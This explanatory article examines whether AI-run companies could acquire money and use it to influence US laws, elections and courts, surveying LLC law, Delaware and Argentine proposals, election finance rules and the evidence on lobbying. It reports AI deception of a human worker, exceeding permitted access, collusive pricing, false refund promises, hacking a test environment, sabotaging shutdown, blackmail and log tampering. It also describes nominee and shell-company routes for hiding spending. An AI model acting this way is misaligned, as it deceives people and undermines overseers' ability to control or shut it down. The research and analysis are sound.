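# How AI Systems with Money Could Influence Laws, Elections and Courts

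## The worry and the steps it depends on

Since the mid-2010s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety and law have discussed the hypothetical risk that automated actors could gain political influence. An automated actor is a company, fund or software agent whose day-to-day decisions, including spending, are made by an AI system. The fear is that such actors could come to hold large sums, spend them on lobbying, elections, publicity and lawsuits, and might then win laws and rulings that work against people and that people cannot easily reverse. No such case has been documented. Human companies and rich individuals have a long record of spending on politics, people have used AI in politics for a much shorter time, and AI systems have managed budgets in a few small experiments.

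### A chain of five steps

The claim is easier to judge in pieces:

1. An automated actor controls money, in amounts that matter politically.
2. The law lets it spend that money on politics, or fails to stop it.
3. The money buys lobbying, campaign advertising, persuasion or lawsuits.
4. Legislators, regulators, voters or judges decide differently as a result.
5. The changed decisions harm people, and people cannot easily undo them.

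Each step depends on the ones before it, so the risk does not arise if any one of them fails. An AI system that earns a fortune for an owner who approves every payment does not control money in the relevant sense. If advertising moves no votes, the chain ends at step four. A bad law that the next parliament repeals is an ordinary political defeat. Step two is a little harder to judge, because a legal ban does not break the chain if an automated actor can get around it with a bribe or a front company.

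Suppose, for illustration only, that each of the five steps has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is then about 33%. At 50% a step, it falls to about 3%. Every step can therefore be plausible while the full chain is unlikely. These figures describe a single attempt, though, and there may be many automated actors. If a hundred of them each had an independent 3% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 95%. In practice the chances are linked, because a law that keeps one AI-run company out of politics keeps out the rest, and voters who have learned to distrust one campaign may distrust the next. The overall risk depends heavily on whether such shared barriers hold.

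Step five separates this risk from ordinary corporate lobbying. Companies have won policies against the public interest before. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades trying to influence both governments and public attitudes. Governments did eventually restrict tobacco, but *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives some reasons why AI's influence might be harder to reverse. If machines do the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings lose their force. A government run by AI systems could preserve one leader's values indefinitely, even after that leader died. And a single global power would face no outside rival.

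Those reasons apply to an extreme outcome, and 80,000 Hours has mostly human rulers in mind. None of those reasons would make a weakened safety rule or a tax break that an AI-run company paid for irreversible. 80,000 Hours also gives reasons why power might stay spread out: AI may turn out less capable than its developers expect, and voters, the press and today's powerful people will all resist newcomers if they can tell what is going on. That condition matters because much political spending is hard to trace.

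### The routes from money to a decision

Most of the literature is about the United States, whose rules are unusually permissive towards political money. There are roughly five ways in.

Lobbying is paid or organised contact with officials to change a law, rule or decision. It includes meetings with legislators and their staff, letters, briefings and suggested wording for bills. It continues between elections and tends to grow when an industry expects new rules. POGO, a US watchdog group, reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that the major AI companies' spending on lobbyists jumped in the third quarter of 2026, amid criticism from both parties and the prospect of tighter regulation. People run those companies, so the jump is evidence about spending by people.

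A donor can give money to a candidate, within legal limits, or pay separately for advertisements about the candidate. If the advertiser does not coordinate with any campaign, US law treats the spending as an independent expenditure and does not limit it. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if it neither gives to candidates nor coordinates with them. "Dark money" groups spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed corporations to make independent expenditures, but they still may not give directly to federal candidates.

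AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter campaign finance law. But money can succeed at step three and still fail at step four. Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC, had raised more than $75 million by October 2026, yet in the general election it was mostly backing candidates in uncompetitive races. Its critics say AI had become so unpopular that candidates did not want the help, according to newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική*, a Greek business article that draws on MarketWatch. Critics also say it set out to copy Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent nearly $200 million in the 2024 cycle,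 some of it to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic. Fairshake got a friendlier Washington, but one of the critics pointed out that voters rarely encounter cryptocurrency, whereas they worry about AI taking their jobs and data centres raising their electricity bills.

In the US, agencies write much of the detailed law. Before adopting a rule, an agency usually has to publish a draft, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them, a process called notice and comment. Agencies don't count comments as votes, so a thousand identical letters need not outweigh a single good one. But if the agency ignores a technical objection, a court may have grounds to strike down the rule. An AI system with money could therefore gain influence by paying for expert arguments, or for enough comments to use up officials' time.

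Influencing public opinion is a slower route. Money can pay for advertising, research institutes, media outlets and astroturfing, which is a campaign disguised as spontaneous public support or opposition. AI has made some of this very cheap. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues describe an automated phone call that used a synthetic copy of President Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. Making a fake like that takes a short clip of real audio and a few dollars.

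Finally, litigation means using lawsuits to overturn a rule, delay it, or wear down an opponent. A nuisance suit is a weak case that makes money because fighting it would cost the defendant more than settling. In *Human Indignity* (2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagines an AI system running a corporation and filing suits the way attackers swamp a website with requests. He assumes that a corporation can act as its own lawyer, but US federal courts require a company to appear through a licensed attorney. For now, then, the AI system would need human lawyers, who can refuse the work.

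### Three cases that look alike

People who write about AI and politics often mix up three situations, and only two of them involve an automated actor at all.

The most common case is a person using AI for a political end. Hodges (2025), in *I Donated to Sherrod Brown via ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT's agent mode, which can operate a web browser, to give Brown $50. The agent found the donation page, clicked the $50 button and started the card payment. When a form asked for personal details, the agent handed control back to Hodges, who completed the payment with a temporary card that expired after one charge. Hodges chose the candidate and the amount, and the money was his, so the first step of the chain did not happen.

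An AI-run company that serves human owners is different because the AI system decides how to spend. Nobody appears to have tried this with a real company and a real election, but *Building a fully automated political ads agency* (Bohrnsen, 2026) describes a fairly close experiment. Bohrnsen and his colleagues at Free Systems, a newsletter about AI and politics, set up four advertising "agencies", each staffed by AI models from a different developer, and gave each one $100 a week to win subscribers through Instagram. A boss model split the budget, other models drafted and criticised the advertisements, and an analyst model fed the results into the next round. After four weeks the agencies were attracting nearly three times as many subscribers as in the first week, at less than half the cost per subscriber. Instagram's owner, Meta, had also barred eight of their advertisements for breaking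 its policies.

The agencies promoted research, not candidates, and had no legal existence. Still, the arrangement shows what human ownership amounts to in practice. The people set the goal and could drop an agency, and after two weeks of poor results they dropped the one that ran on the Kimi models. But they did not choose the individual advertisements, including the eight that broke the rules.

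The third case is an AI system that pursues aims no person chose. There is no political example of this. *Wanted*, a September 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, describes perhaps the nearest real event. It reports that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health-data portal and reached non-public files. By OpenAI's account, the company did not notice until August. The agent went beyond what anyone had permitted, but this does not show that it had political aims of its own or that it could run a lobbying campaign.

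What could stop the spending depends on whether a human controls the money. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argues that a government can threaten a company's human controller with prison, and friends and colleagues can shame him, while an entity with no human controller risks only its assets. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and his wife had planned a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, but newmoney reports that they cancelled it after criticism from OpenAI employees who want stricter regulation. If an AI system had held the money, it is hard to see who could have put similar pressure on it, unless its designers had built in some regard for such objections.

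Studies of people who use AI to write letters or persuade voters are relevant to steps three and four, since a message that works for a human client would presumably work for an AI client too. They don't show whether an AI system could acquire a fortune or would want to spend it on politics.

### Where the idea came from

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) described an early version of the lobbying AI in *Unethical Research*. Computer security researchers publish attacks so that others can build defences, and the paper does the same for AI by examining how someone might build a malevolent system on purpose. They reasoned that such a system would avoid open force because people would notice it. It would instead run a network of normal-looking corporations whose employees need not know who or what was in charge. It would also seek control of the US House and Senate by lobbying, which takes a fraction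 of the time and energy of other methods. Favourable laws would then add to its influence and make the next ones easier to get.

Their evidence that lobbying is cheap comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whom they credit with showing that 0.05% of the US population can consistently pass laws against the will of the majority. Their argument depends on this claim about what people can do with money. If a small group of rich people cannot reliably get the laws it wants, an AI system with the same budget has no obvious way to do so either.

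In a 2018 paper, Yampolskiy described AI-run corporations that never die and grow rich enough to use their wealth for political power. He relied on legal scholars who argue that a person can put an algorithm in control of a limited liability company. These corporations could oppose minimum-wage laws, finance politicians and help place friendly judges on the Supreme Court, and those judges might then expand the rights of such companies. In his illustration, a million dollars invested for 150 years at the past century's rate of return grows to $1.6 trillion, before adjusting for inflation.

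That implies a return of about 10% a year. With inflation at 3%, the $1.6 trillion would buy what roughly $19 billion buys today, which would pay for a great deal of lobbying but is far less than the trillionaire in the scenario would have. The calculation also assumes that nobody taxes the company, robs it or shuts it down for 150 years. Yampolskiy also misreads *Citizens United* as allowing unlimited corporate donations to politicians. The mistake does little harm to his argument, because the ruling does allow unlimited independent spending, which would serve his corporations nearly as well.

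In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) built a working prototype that used a language model to pick out the bills in Congress that mattered to particular companies and draft letters to the bills' sponsors. He wrote that "lobbying may be the first crack in AI influence on public policy". He worried less about an AI that schemes than about a gradual handover. Firms save time and money whenever they remove a human check, so a tool that helps lobbyists can turn into something that lobbies, without anyone having decided that it should. Policy might then drift towards results that only appear close to what people want. This also concerned Nay because he hopes that AI systems can learn human values from the law, which records what democracies have chosen, and AI influence on the law would corrupt that record.

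He also thought cheaper lobbying might help charities and ordinary citizens more than it helps rich organisations. He conceded that campaign donations arguably have more influence than anything a language model can write, which makes the cost of letters a poor guide to the cost of influence.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could suffer an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence even if no AI system ever plots anything. In their account, companies replace workers with AI because it is profitable, use the profits to shape policy and public opinion in favour of more replacement, and so grow richer still. They list lobbying, campaign donations and corruption among the ways economic power influences the state, along with politicians' tendency to look after whichever industries keep their constituents prosperous. An economy that ran mainly on AI would influence governments in this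 last way even if no automated actor spent money on politics. A ban on such spending would break the chain at step two but leave this influence in place.

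## How an AI system could hold money and have standing in law

A program can control money without owning it. Anyone or anything with the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it. The key is a long secret number that authorises payments, and the network doesn't check whether its holder is human. An AI agent with a key could buy online advertising today. But it could not sue to recover stolen coins, sign a lease that a judge would enforce, or open an ordinary bank account, because software is not a legal person. A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, such as a human being or a corporation.

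Legal scholars have concentrated on companies as a way for AI systems to control money. If an AI system runs a company, the company owns the money and the system decides where it goes. The important question is then how many humans the company still needs.

### The company with no members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, thinks the number may be zero. He made the case in several articles, among them *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), and it rests on how loosely US states regulate the limited liability company, or LLC. A corporation needs a board, and as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026), Delaware requires every director to be a natural person. An LLC needs no board. Its owners, the "members", write an operating agreement, a private contract about who runs the company and how, and courts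 will enforce nearly anything they put in it. Bayern's recipe goes roughly like this:

1. A person registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She puts money into the company.
4. She resigns, which leaves a company with no members and an operating agreement that still stands.

The last step is doubtful because, under the model LLC statute that many states have adopted in some form, a company that has no members for 90 days in a row dissolves. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override, since it is not on the statute's list of rules that members may not change. If a court disagreed, two such companies might own each other, so that neither ever lacked a member. Under either arrangement, the program controls the company, but only the company is a legal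 person.

Lynn LoPucki went further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), arguing that algorithms could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, so fixing American LLC law would achieve little. Companies can move their legal home quickly, and governments, above all in the United States, often do not know who controls the companies they register. Places that earn fees from registering companies would also compete to register those controlled by algorithms. LoPucki expected such entities to do best in crime, where having nobody to send to prison is the greatest advantage.

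Critics replied that the legislators who wrote these statutes assumed every company would have people behind it, and that judges would find a way to interpret the statutes to match that assumption. Bayern answered in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that legislators made LLCs flexible on purpose, and that courts apply statutes as written even when the result is strange. The practical obstacles seem harder to dismiss. The US tax authority requires the name of a human "responsible party" before it issues a company's tax number, and banks have to identify at least one individual who controls a corporate customer. A company with no people in it could therefore own property on paper but struggle to open a bank account.

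No reported court decision accepts or squarely rejects Bayern's structure. The closest cases involve decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote with digital tokens and whose rules run as software. In 2022 and 2023, one federal judge in California let a regulator sue a DAO as an unincorporated association, and another let a claim proceed that a DAO's token holders were general partners and so were personally liable for its losses. These rulings show judges looking for the people behind the software, but they don't settle Bayern's point because the DAOs had not registered as LLCs.

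### Three proposals to make it official

The Argentine government sent Congress a rewrite of company law on 29 May 2026, and President Javier Milei promoted it in the *Financial Times* as a home for "non-human corporations". In a passage translated into Czech in Newstream's *Filozof Harari se pustil do Mileie. Nelidské korporace mohou přinést zlo, varuje*, he argued that AI agents must use independent judgment to be useful, that this creates real risks, and that such companies therefore could not exist without limited liability. Human shareholders would be optional.

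The bill did not go as far as the article. It defines a *Sociedad Automatizada*, or automated company, as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation, according to *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026). The company must include the word "Automatizada" in its name. Reports differ on who would run such a company. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the original text as allowing AI agents to fill the board, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. Corporate lawyers told the broadcaster CNA in July that the company would need a human administrator to oversee it and would itself be liable for damage its AI caused. According to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*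 (Stanciuc, 2026), even the bill's most autonomous form, a DAO that keeps its records on a blockchain, would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

The government then publicly backed down in August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling party's senators, announced an amendment to require an identifiable human, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). La Nación's *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina “tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo”* (2026) reports that Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister who signed the *Financial Times* article with Milei, now describes the design as human supervision and autonomous operation, and claims that Congress has reached a consensus on it. In early October the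 bill was still in committee. If it passes in that form, an AI system could still decide how an Argentine company spends its money from day to day, but there would be an identifiable person for a court to summon.

Delaware's proposal is the more detailed of the two, and Delaware matters because 68% of the Fortune 500 had their legal home there in 2022. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, managed by an AI agent, with a single member that can be a person or another company. The member must keep the AIC adequately funded, and is otherwise liable for its debts only if the member uses it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with an end date. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney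 General and the state's chief justice would decide who gets in, and officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it.

According to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the draft would also require each AIC's AI to check planned actions against coded limits before carrying them out, and to keep a detailed log. The draft includes presumptions about what the AI knew and intended, because much of company law depends on people's states of mind, and an AIC might have no people. Fasken also relays a concern that an AI agent might be able to alter the logs inspectors use to judge it, since agents in recent security incidents have ignored instructions and tampered with records.

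The plan's two main promoters are Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay, who built the lobbying prototype in 2023. Nay now runs Norm Ai, which sells legal AI agents, and the two write that Norm Ai leads the "public-private partnership" developing the rules for industry. Norm Ai (2026) says it has raised more than $140 million from investors such as Blackstone and Vanguard, and describes its business as legal infrastructure for AI agents. It would presumably gain customers if a state created AI-run companies.

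Some Delaware politicians are uneasy about this. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that the state paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September. Krista Griffith, a state representative on the subcommittee that examined the idea, says the subcommittee worked separately from the Secretary of State and that choosing vendors was not its job. A lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger drafted the bill. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that the firm said practising lawyers have always helped to write the state's company law. That is true, and it also means that people with a commercial stake are helping to set the terms on which AI systems may own property, well before any AI system could ask for them.

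In late October James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, demanded the state's documents and said the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. The draft had not yet reached the governor or the legislature, because the state's AI Commission still had questions. Fasken wrote on 30 November that it expects legislators to take up the draft when they return in January 2027.

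The third proposal, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, has not been put into practice. Arbel and colleagues want to solve a different problem. AI agents copy themselves, split, merge and disappear, so when one of them does harm, nobody can tell which one did it or for whom. Humans would own the A-corp, and their names would go on a public register. AI systems would run it through a cryptographic key. Whichever system holds the owner's key could spend the company's assets, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. It could also issue tokens with narrower powers to other agents, such as one allowing purchases up to $100. Every act would carry a signature, which investigators could trace back through the tokens to the company and then to its owners.

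The A-corp could not excuse itself by blaming a rogue subagent, because the subagent would not legally exist. Owners would have limited liability, so they could lose at most their stake, with the usual exceptions, such as when a court holds owners personally liable for a company they left without funds. The authors say they could accept stricter liability if experience showed a need for it. They also answer the objection that A-corps would lead to AI oligarchy and gradual disempowerment.

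| | Who owns it | Who decides | Who pays for harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina's automated company | Shareholders; Milei said humans were optional | AI agents day to day, with a human supervisor | The company; in the DAO form, also a human promoter for obligations at formation | In committee in early October 2026 |
| Delaware's AIC | One member, a person or a company | An AI manager within coded limits | The AIC; the member too, after fraud, wilful lawbreaking or underfunding | Draft; legislators return in January 2027 |
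| A-corp | Humans on a public register | Whichever AI systems hold the key | The A-corp; owners up to their stake, sometimes more | Academic proposal |

LoPucki's prediction about competition for fees has held up fairly well so far. Fasken reports that Delaware gets more than $2 billion, about a third of its revenue, from the companies on its register, and that Texas and Nevada have been luring some of them away. It also reports that Delaware's Secretary of State has mentioned the money AICs could bring in. Milei's office told CNA that it wants to make Argentina attractive to automated companies. But both governments have come under pressure to keep humans responsible, and Argentina's government has given in, which one would not expect from LoPucki's account.

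### States that have refused

Some US states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Idaho declared in 2022 that artificial intelligence, animals, natural features and inanimate objects may not have personhood. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of "person" in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. The laws also cover rivers and animals because legislators were reacting to campaigns for the rights of nature as well.

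It is unclear whether these laws would stop an AI-run company. Bayern's program, Delaware's AI manager and Argentina's agents would all lack personhood, as Idaho requires, because the company would be the legal person instead. CNA lists Utah among the states that have set up legal frameworks for businesses to experiment with AI. A bill that Ohio legislators introduced in 2025 addresses the gap more directly, by barring AI systems from serving as company officers or directors and from owning property. Even a law like that would have limited reach, because American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company is registered to questions about how the company is run. If a Delaware AIC traded in Ohio, Delaware's rules about its manager would usually still apply.

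### What US election law would do with such a company

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, a critic of the Argentine plan, calls legal personhood a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. In his reply to Milei, quoted in El Litoral's *Milei y un intercambio directó sobre IA con un historiador*, he wrote that non-human corporations, with AI agents making every decision, could presumably sue people and donate to political campaigns. Ámbito's *Yuval Harari volvió a criticar la propuesta de Javier Milei* reports that he has also asked what would happen if a country's richest corporation belonged to no human and gave politicians money in return for more rights for AIs. This is a thought experiment, and Harari gives no real example.

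In a US federal election, the ban on direct corporate gifts to candidates would rule out the simplest version of his scenario. The ban also covers any LLC that has chosen to be taxed as a corporation. If an LLC has one human member and has not made that choice, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) treats its gift as the member's own and applies the member's personal limit of $3,500 per candidate per election for 2025–26. A Delaware AIC with a human owner would probably fall under the same rule. Bayern's memberless company would not fit any of these categories, because the FEC would have nobody to attribute the gift to.

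The law treats independent spending differently. Neither *Citizens United* nor the later appeals court ruling that allows unlimited gifts to super PACs depends on whether a human decided to give or spend the money. As the law stands, an American company run by AI could therefore pay for as much independent election advertising as it could afford.

It is less certain whether the Constitution would protect that spending. *Citizens United* rests partly on voters' right to hear arguments whatever their source, which would apply equally to an AI-run company. But the decision also describes corporations as associations of citizens who don't lose their right to speak by organising, and a company with no citizens in it could hardly claim that. If Congress wanted to bar such companies from election spending, it could cite *Bluman v. FEC* (2011). In that case, a federal court upheld the ban on election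 spending by foreign nationals because a country may reserve its elections for members of its own political community, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision. A court might accept the same argument about software, but none has considered it.

The foreign-national ban would catch some AI-run companies. It covers any company that is organised abroad or has its main place of business there, so Argentina's automated companies could not pay for advertising in American elections. The ban also stops foreign nationals from taking part in an American company's decisions about election spending. This is easy to apply to a human executive, who either is a citizen or permanent resident or isn't. An AI system is neither, but it isn't a foreign national either, because the definition covers foreign organisations and individuals, and courts have read "individual" in other statutes, such as patent law,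 to mean a human being. If a foreign engineer wrote the instructions that the system follows, the FEC might say that the engineer took part in the decision, but a rule about which people take part in a decision fits poorly when a model makes it.

Disclosure is the remaining protection. Anyone who spends more than $250 in a year on independent expenditures has to report it to the FEC, and super PACs must name donors who give more than $200. The reports would show the company's name but not that an AI system runs it. Lobbying law has a similar gap, because the federal statute defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client pays to contact officials. A company that hired a lobbyist would have to register once its spending passed a threshold, but under the statute's wording, a company whose software wrote to congressional staff directly might not have employed one.

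### Human stand-ins

An AI system blocked by one of these rules could look for a person to act on its behalf, and some of these arrangements would clearly be crimes. If an AI-run company gave fifty people money to donate in their own names, both the company and the donors would break the federal ban on giving in another person's name. When prosecutors bring such cases against human donors, they usually rely on bank records or a participant who reveals the scheme.

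The legal versions are easier. A company can hire a lobbyist, a law firm or a media buyer, and none of them has to ask who makes the decisions. It can find someone to act as its responsible party for the tax authority and its controller at the bank, then register another company to hold the money. Arbel and colleagues note that many states do not require an LLC to disclose its owners. In Delaware and Wyoming, the founding document needs little more than a name and the address of an agent who accepts legal papers. Since March 2025, the US Treasury has exempted American-formed companies from reporting their real owners. A donation to a super PAC could then appear under the name of an LLC whose owner is another LLC. This would also be illegal if the purpose was to hide the true donor, but the authorities could act only if someone discovered it.

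Some evidence suggests that an AI system can recruit a human under a pretext. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI let an outside evaluator test whether the model could gather resources. With help from the researchers, the model asked a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Persuading a lawyer to act as the public face of a company for years would be much harder, but the test suggests that a stand-in need not know who they are working for. Pistono and Yampolskiy imagined that the employees of a malevolent AI would be similarly unaware.

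A nominee also brings back some of the human pressure that an AI-run company would lack, because he can go to prison, resign or talk to a reporter. Nominees therefore make the scheme easier to set up but also easier to expose, and a system that needs several of them for years risks exposure every day. If the law let agents spend only through an A-corp, every payment would also carry a signature that could be traced to an owner on a public register. The paper proposing A-corps argues that voluntary adoption would be insufficient, which seems right for anyone with something to hide.

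### How much money AI systems control now

The documented sums are small, and the large figures in the news are mostly something else.

AI systems have already managed real money, but in accounts that someone else owned and could close. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with control over stock, prices and a starting balance of about $1,000. After roughly a month the shop was worth less than $800, partly because the model sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked. Later that year the company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human help. Two made money and four lost it.

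The best-known case of a rich AI is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey ran on the social network X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Someone then created a joke cryptocurrency, GOAT, based on the theme of the bot's posts. The bot promoted it, and admirers sent the bot tokens. GOAT's total market value passed $1 billion that November, and the bot's own share was worth more than a million dollars. The press called it the first AI millionaire, which was generous, since this wealth was only on paper and Ayrey reviewed the bot's posts and looked after its wallet.

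A large holding of a small token usually sells for much less than its value at the quoted price. Many small tokens trade through an automated pool that holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars and sets its price so that *x* times *y* stays constant. Suppose the pool holds one million tokens and $100,000. The price is then 10 cents, and an AI system with ten million tokens seems to have $1 million. If it sells them all, the pool will hold eleven million tokens, so its dollars must fall to $100,000 ÷ 11, or about $9,100. The system gets the other $90,900 before fees, so it can spend only 9% of the apparent $1 million on lobbyists or anything else.

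Investment funds are at the other end. Bridgewater, a large American hedge fund, opened a fund of about $2 billion in 2024 that bases its investment decisions mainly on machine learning. That is more than enough money to matter politically, but the system only chooses trades. It has no authority to hire a lobbyist, the fund's clients own the money, and Bridgewater's staff can switch the system off. This case comes closest to the first of the five steps in the chain by dollar amount, but the system has nowhere near enough discretion to meet it. AI-run companies currently have wide discretion, but over only a few thousand dollars.

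Both limits could change quickly. Newer models have overtaken those used in the 2025 experiments, and a firm that trusts an AI system with $10,000 this year may trust it with far more once the system makes money. An AIC could start with as much money as its owner chose to put in.

### Why it would spend on politics

An owner might tell an AI to spend money on politics. This requires no new assumption about AI. The software that entered Hodges's $50 donation followed an instruction, and an AI manager with a larger budget could follow a larger one. The spending would reflect the owner's politics, and the AI would change how cheaply and discreetly the owner could act. In Delaware the sandbox committee might forbid such spending, but the draft itself allows an AIC "any lawful purpose" apart from banking, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, and political spending is lawful. Delaware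 Public Media notes that AICs would not deal with the general public, but that limit seems aimed at protecting consumers and might not cover a donation to a super PAC.

A company can also end up in politics because it wants to make money. The money an actor gains when a law, rule or ruling goes its way is its *policy gain*. Suppose a rule change would bring a company a policy gain of $10 million, and lobbying for it costs $100,000. The lobbying is profitable on average if it raises the chance of the change by more than one percentage point. An AI manager told to maximise profit could do this calculation as well as a human manager, even if nobody had mentioned politics. Whether $100,000 of lobbying can raise the chance that much depends on how legislatures respond, and the evidence on this comes from human spenders.

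Experiments suggest that AI systems with a profit goal will try methods that their owners did not request. In early 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance while running a simulated vending machine. The model agreed prices with its rivals, which were also AI models, and told a customer that a refund was coming when it had decided not to send one. It may have realised that it was in a simulation, and the instruction came close to asking for ruthless behaviour. Harari relies on a similar test by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models from OpenAI and DeepSeek often hacked the game environment when they were losing to a strong chess program. Infobae's *Yuval Noah Harari destacó a Milei como un político audaz* (2026) reports that he asks readers to imagine that the game is corporate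 competition and the environment is their country.

Arbel and colleagues' answer to this addresses crime but not politics. An A-corp that breaks the law risks paying damages, so an AI manager that needs the money for its goals will take care to avoid them, even if it does not care about the law itself. Fines are supposed to work the same way on ordinary companies. But lobbying and independent expenditures are legal, so the manager has no penalty to avoid. The more carefully such a system responded to legal incentives, the more attractive it would find a lawful way to change them. Harari's concern that an AI chief executive cannot be imprisoned makes no difference here, because human executives do not go to prison for lobbying either.

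The last possible motive is an aim that no person chose. Arbel and colleagues argue that nearly any goal gives an AI agent a reason to want money and computing power, since it cannot run without computing power. If so, an agent might value laws that protect its property or make it harder to shut down. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tests about shutdown. In one test that Arbel and colleagues cite, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the researchers told it to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. Several models resisted more when told that no other copy existed. Anthropic researchers have also reported that models attempted blackmail in some test scenarios to avoid being switched off.

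These results suggest that models tend to resist interruption during a short task, though the tendency depends heavily on wording. None of the tests gave the model money or a way to influence legislation. To spend money on politics for its own benefit, a system would need a goal that lasted for years, an understanding of which laws affected it, and the patience to spend now to influence a vote in the next legislative session, while hiding all of this from its owner. OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026, so it would be rash to rule out persistence or concealment in general. But there is no experimental evidence yet that an AI system would choose political spending to pursue its goals.

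AI-run companies could come to spend money on politics without any AI system planning to gain power. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that waste their resources to run out of money and disappear, while the better-organised ones survive. Suppose that a few AI-run companies happen to pay for lobbying, perhaps because an owner once suggested it or a consultant sold them a package, and that the lobbying works. Those companies would grow faster than the rest, and new owners would copy their settings. After some years, most of the large ones might be spending on politics. Human firms could come to do this in the same way, which is one reason to look first at what their political spending has achieved.

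## Whether money changes what legislatures and regulators decide

If political money reliably bought laws, companies would presumably spend far more of it. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, when American campaigns cost about $200 million. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics*, found that the puzzle remained three decades later, although campaign spending had grown. Candidates, parties and other organisations raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. Defence contractors and people connected with them gave $13.2 million, and the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement.

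Some political contributions appear to have earned very large returns. Ansolabehere and colleagues discuss an estimate that $192,000 in contributions from the sugar industry saved its subsidy in a 1985 House vote. The subsidy survived by 267 to 146, but by that estimate it would have lost by 203 to 210 without the contributions. It was worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years. Investors who believed in such returns would have moved money into politics until the returns fell. Yet 40% of the Fortune 500 had no political action committee (PAC), the account through which a company's managers can give to candidates, and the average PAC contribution was $1,700, when the legal limit was $10,000.

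Ansolabehere and colleagues think most political donors give for the same reasons people give to charity, because they care and can afford it, and not as an investment. About 21 million Americans gave in the 2000 election, roughly $115 each, which is too little to buy a favour from Congress. Even the 94 top executives whose records the researchers checked gave only about 0.05% of their pay, close to the 0.04% of national income that the whole country spent on campaigns.

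They also reviewed nearly 40 earlier studies of whether contributions sway votes. About three in four estimates showed either no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. For their own test, they used scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that rates House members from 0 to 100 on how often they vote its way. In a simple comparison of members between 1978 and 1994, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a difference of at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30. When they compared each member only with his or her own record in other years, the effect of contributions disappeared.

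That last step matters because donors choose whom to fund. Companies tend to give to legislators who already agree with them, so a simple comparison of legislators can make money look persuasive even when it changed no one's mind. If a company instead gives mostly to undecided legislators and ignores its safe supporters, contributions will look useless even where they work. Comparing members with themselves removes the first problem but not all of the second, since a company may give more in exactly the years when a member is wavering.

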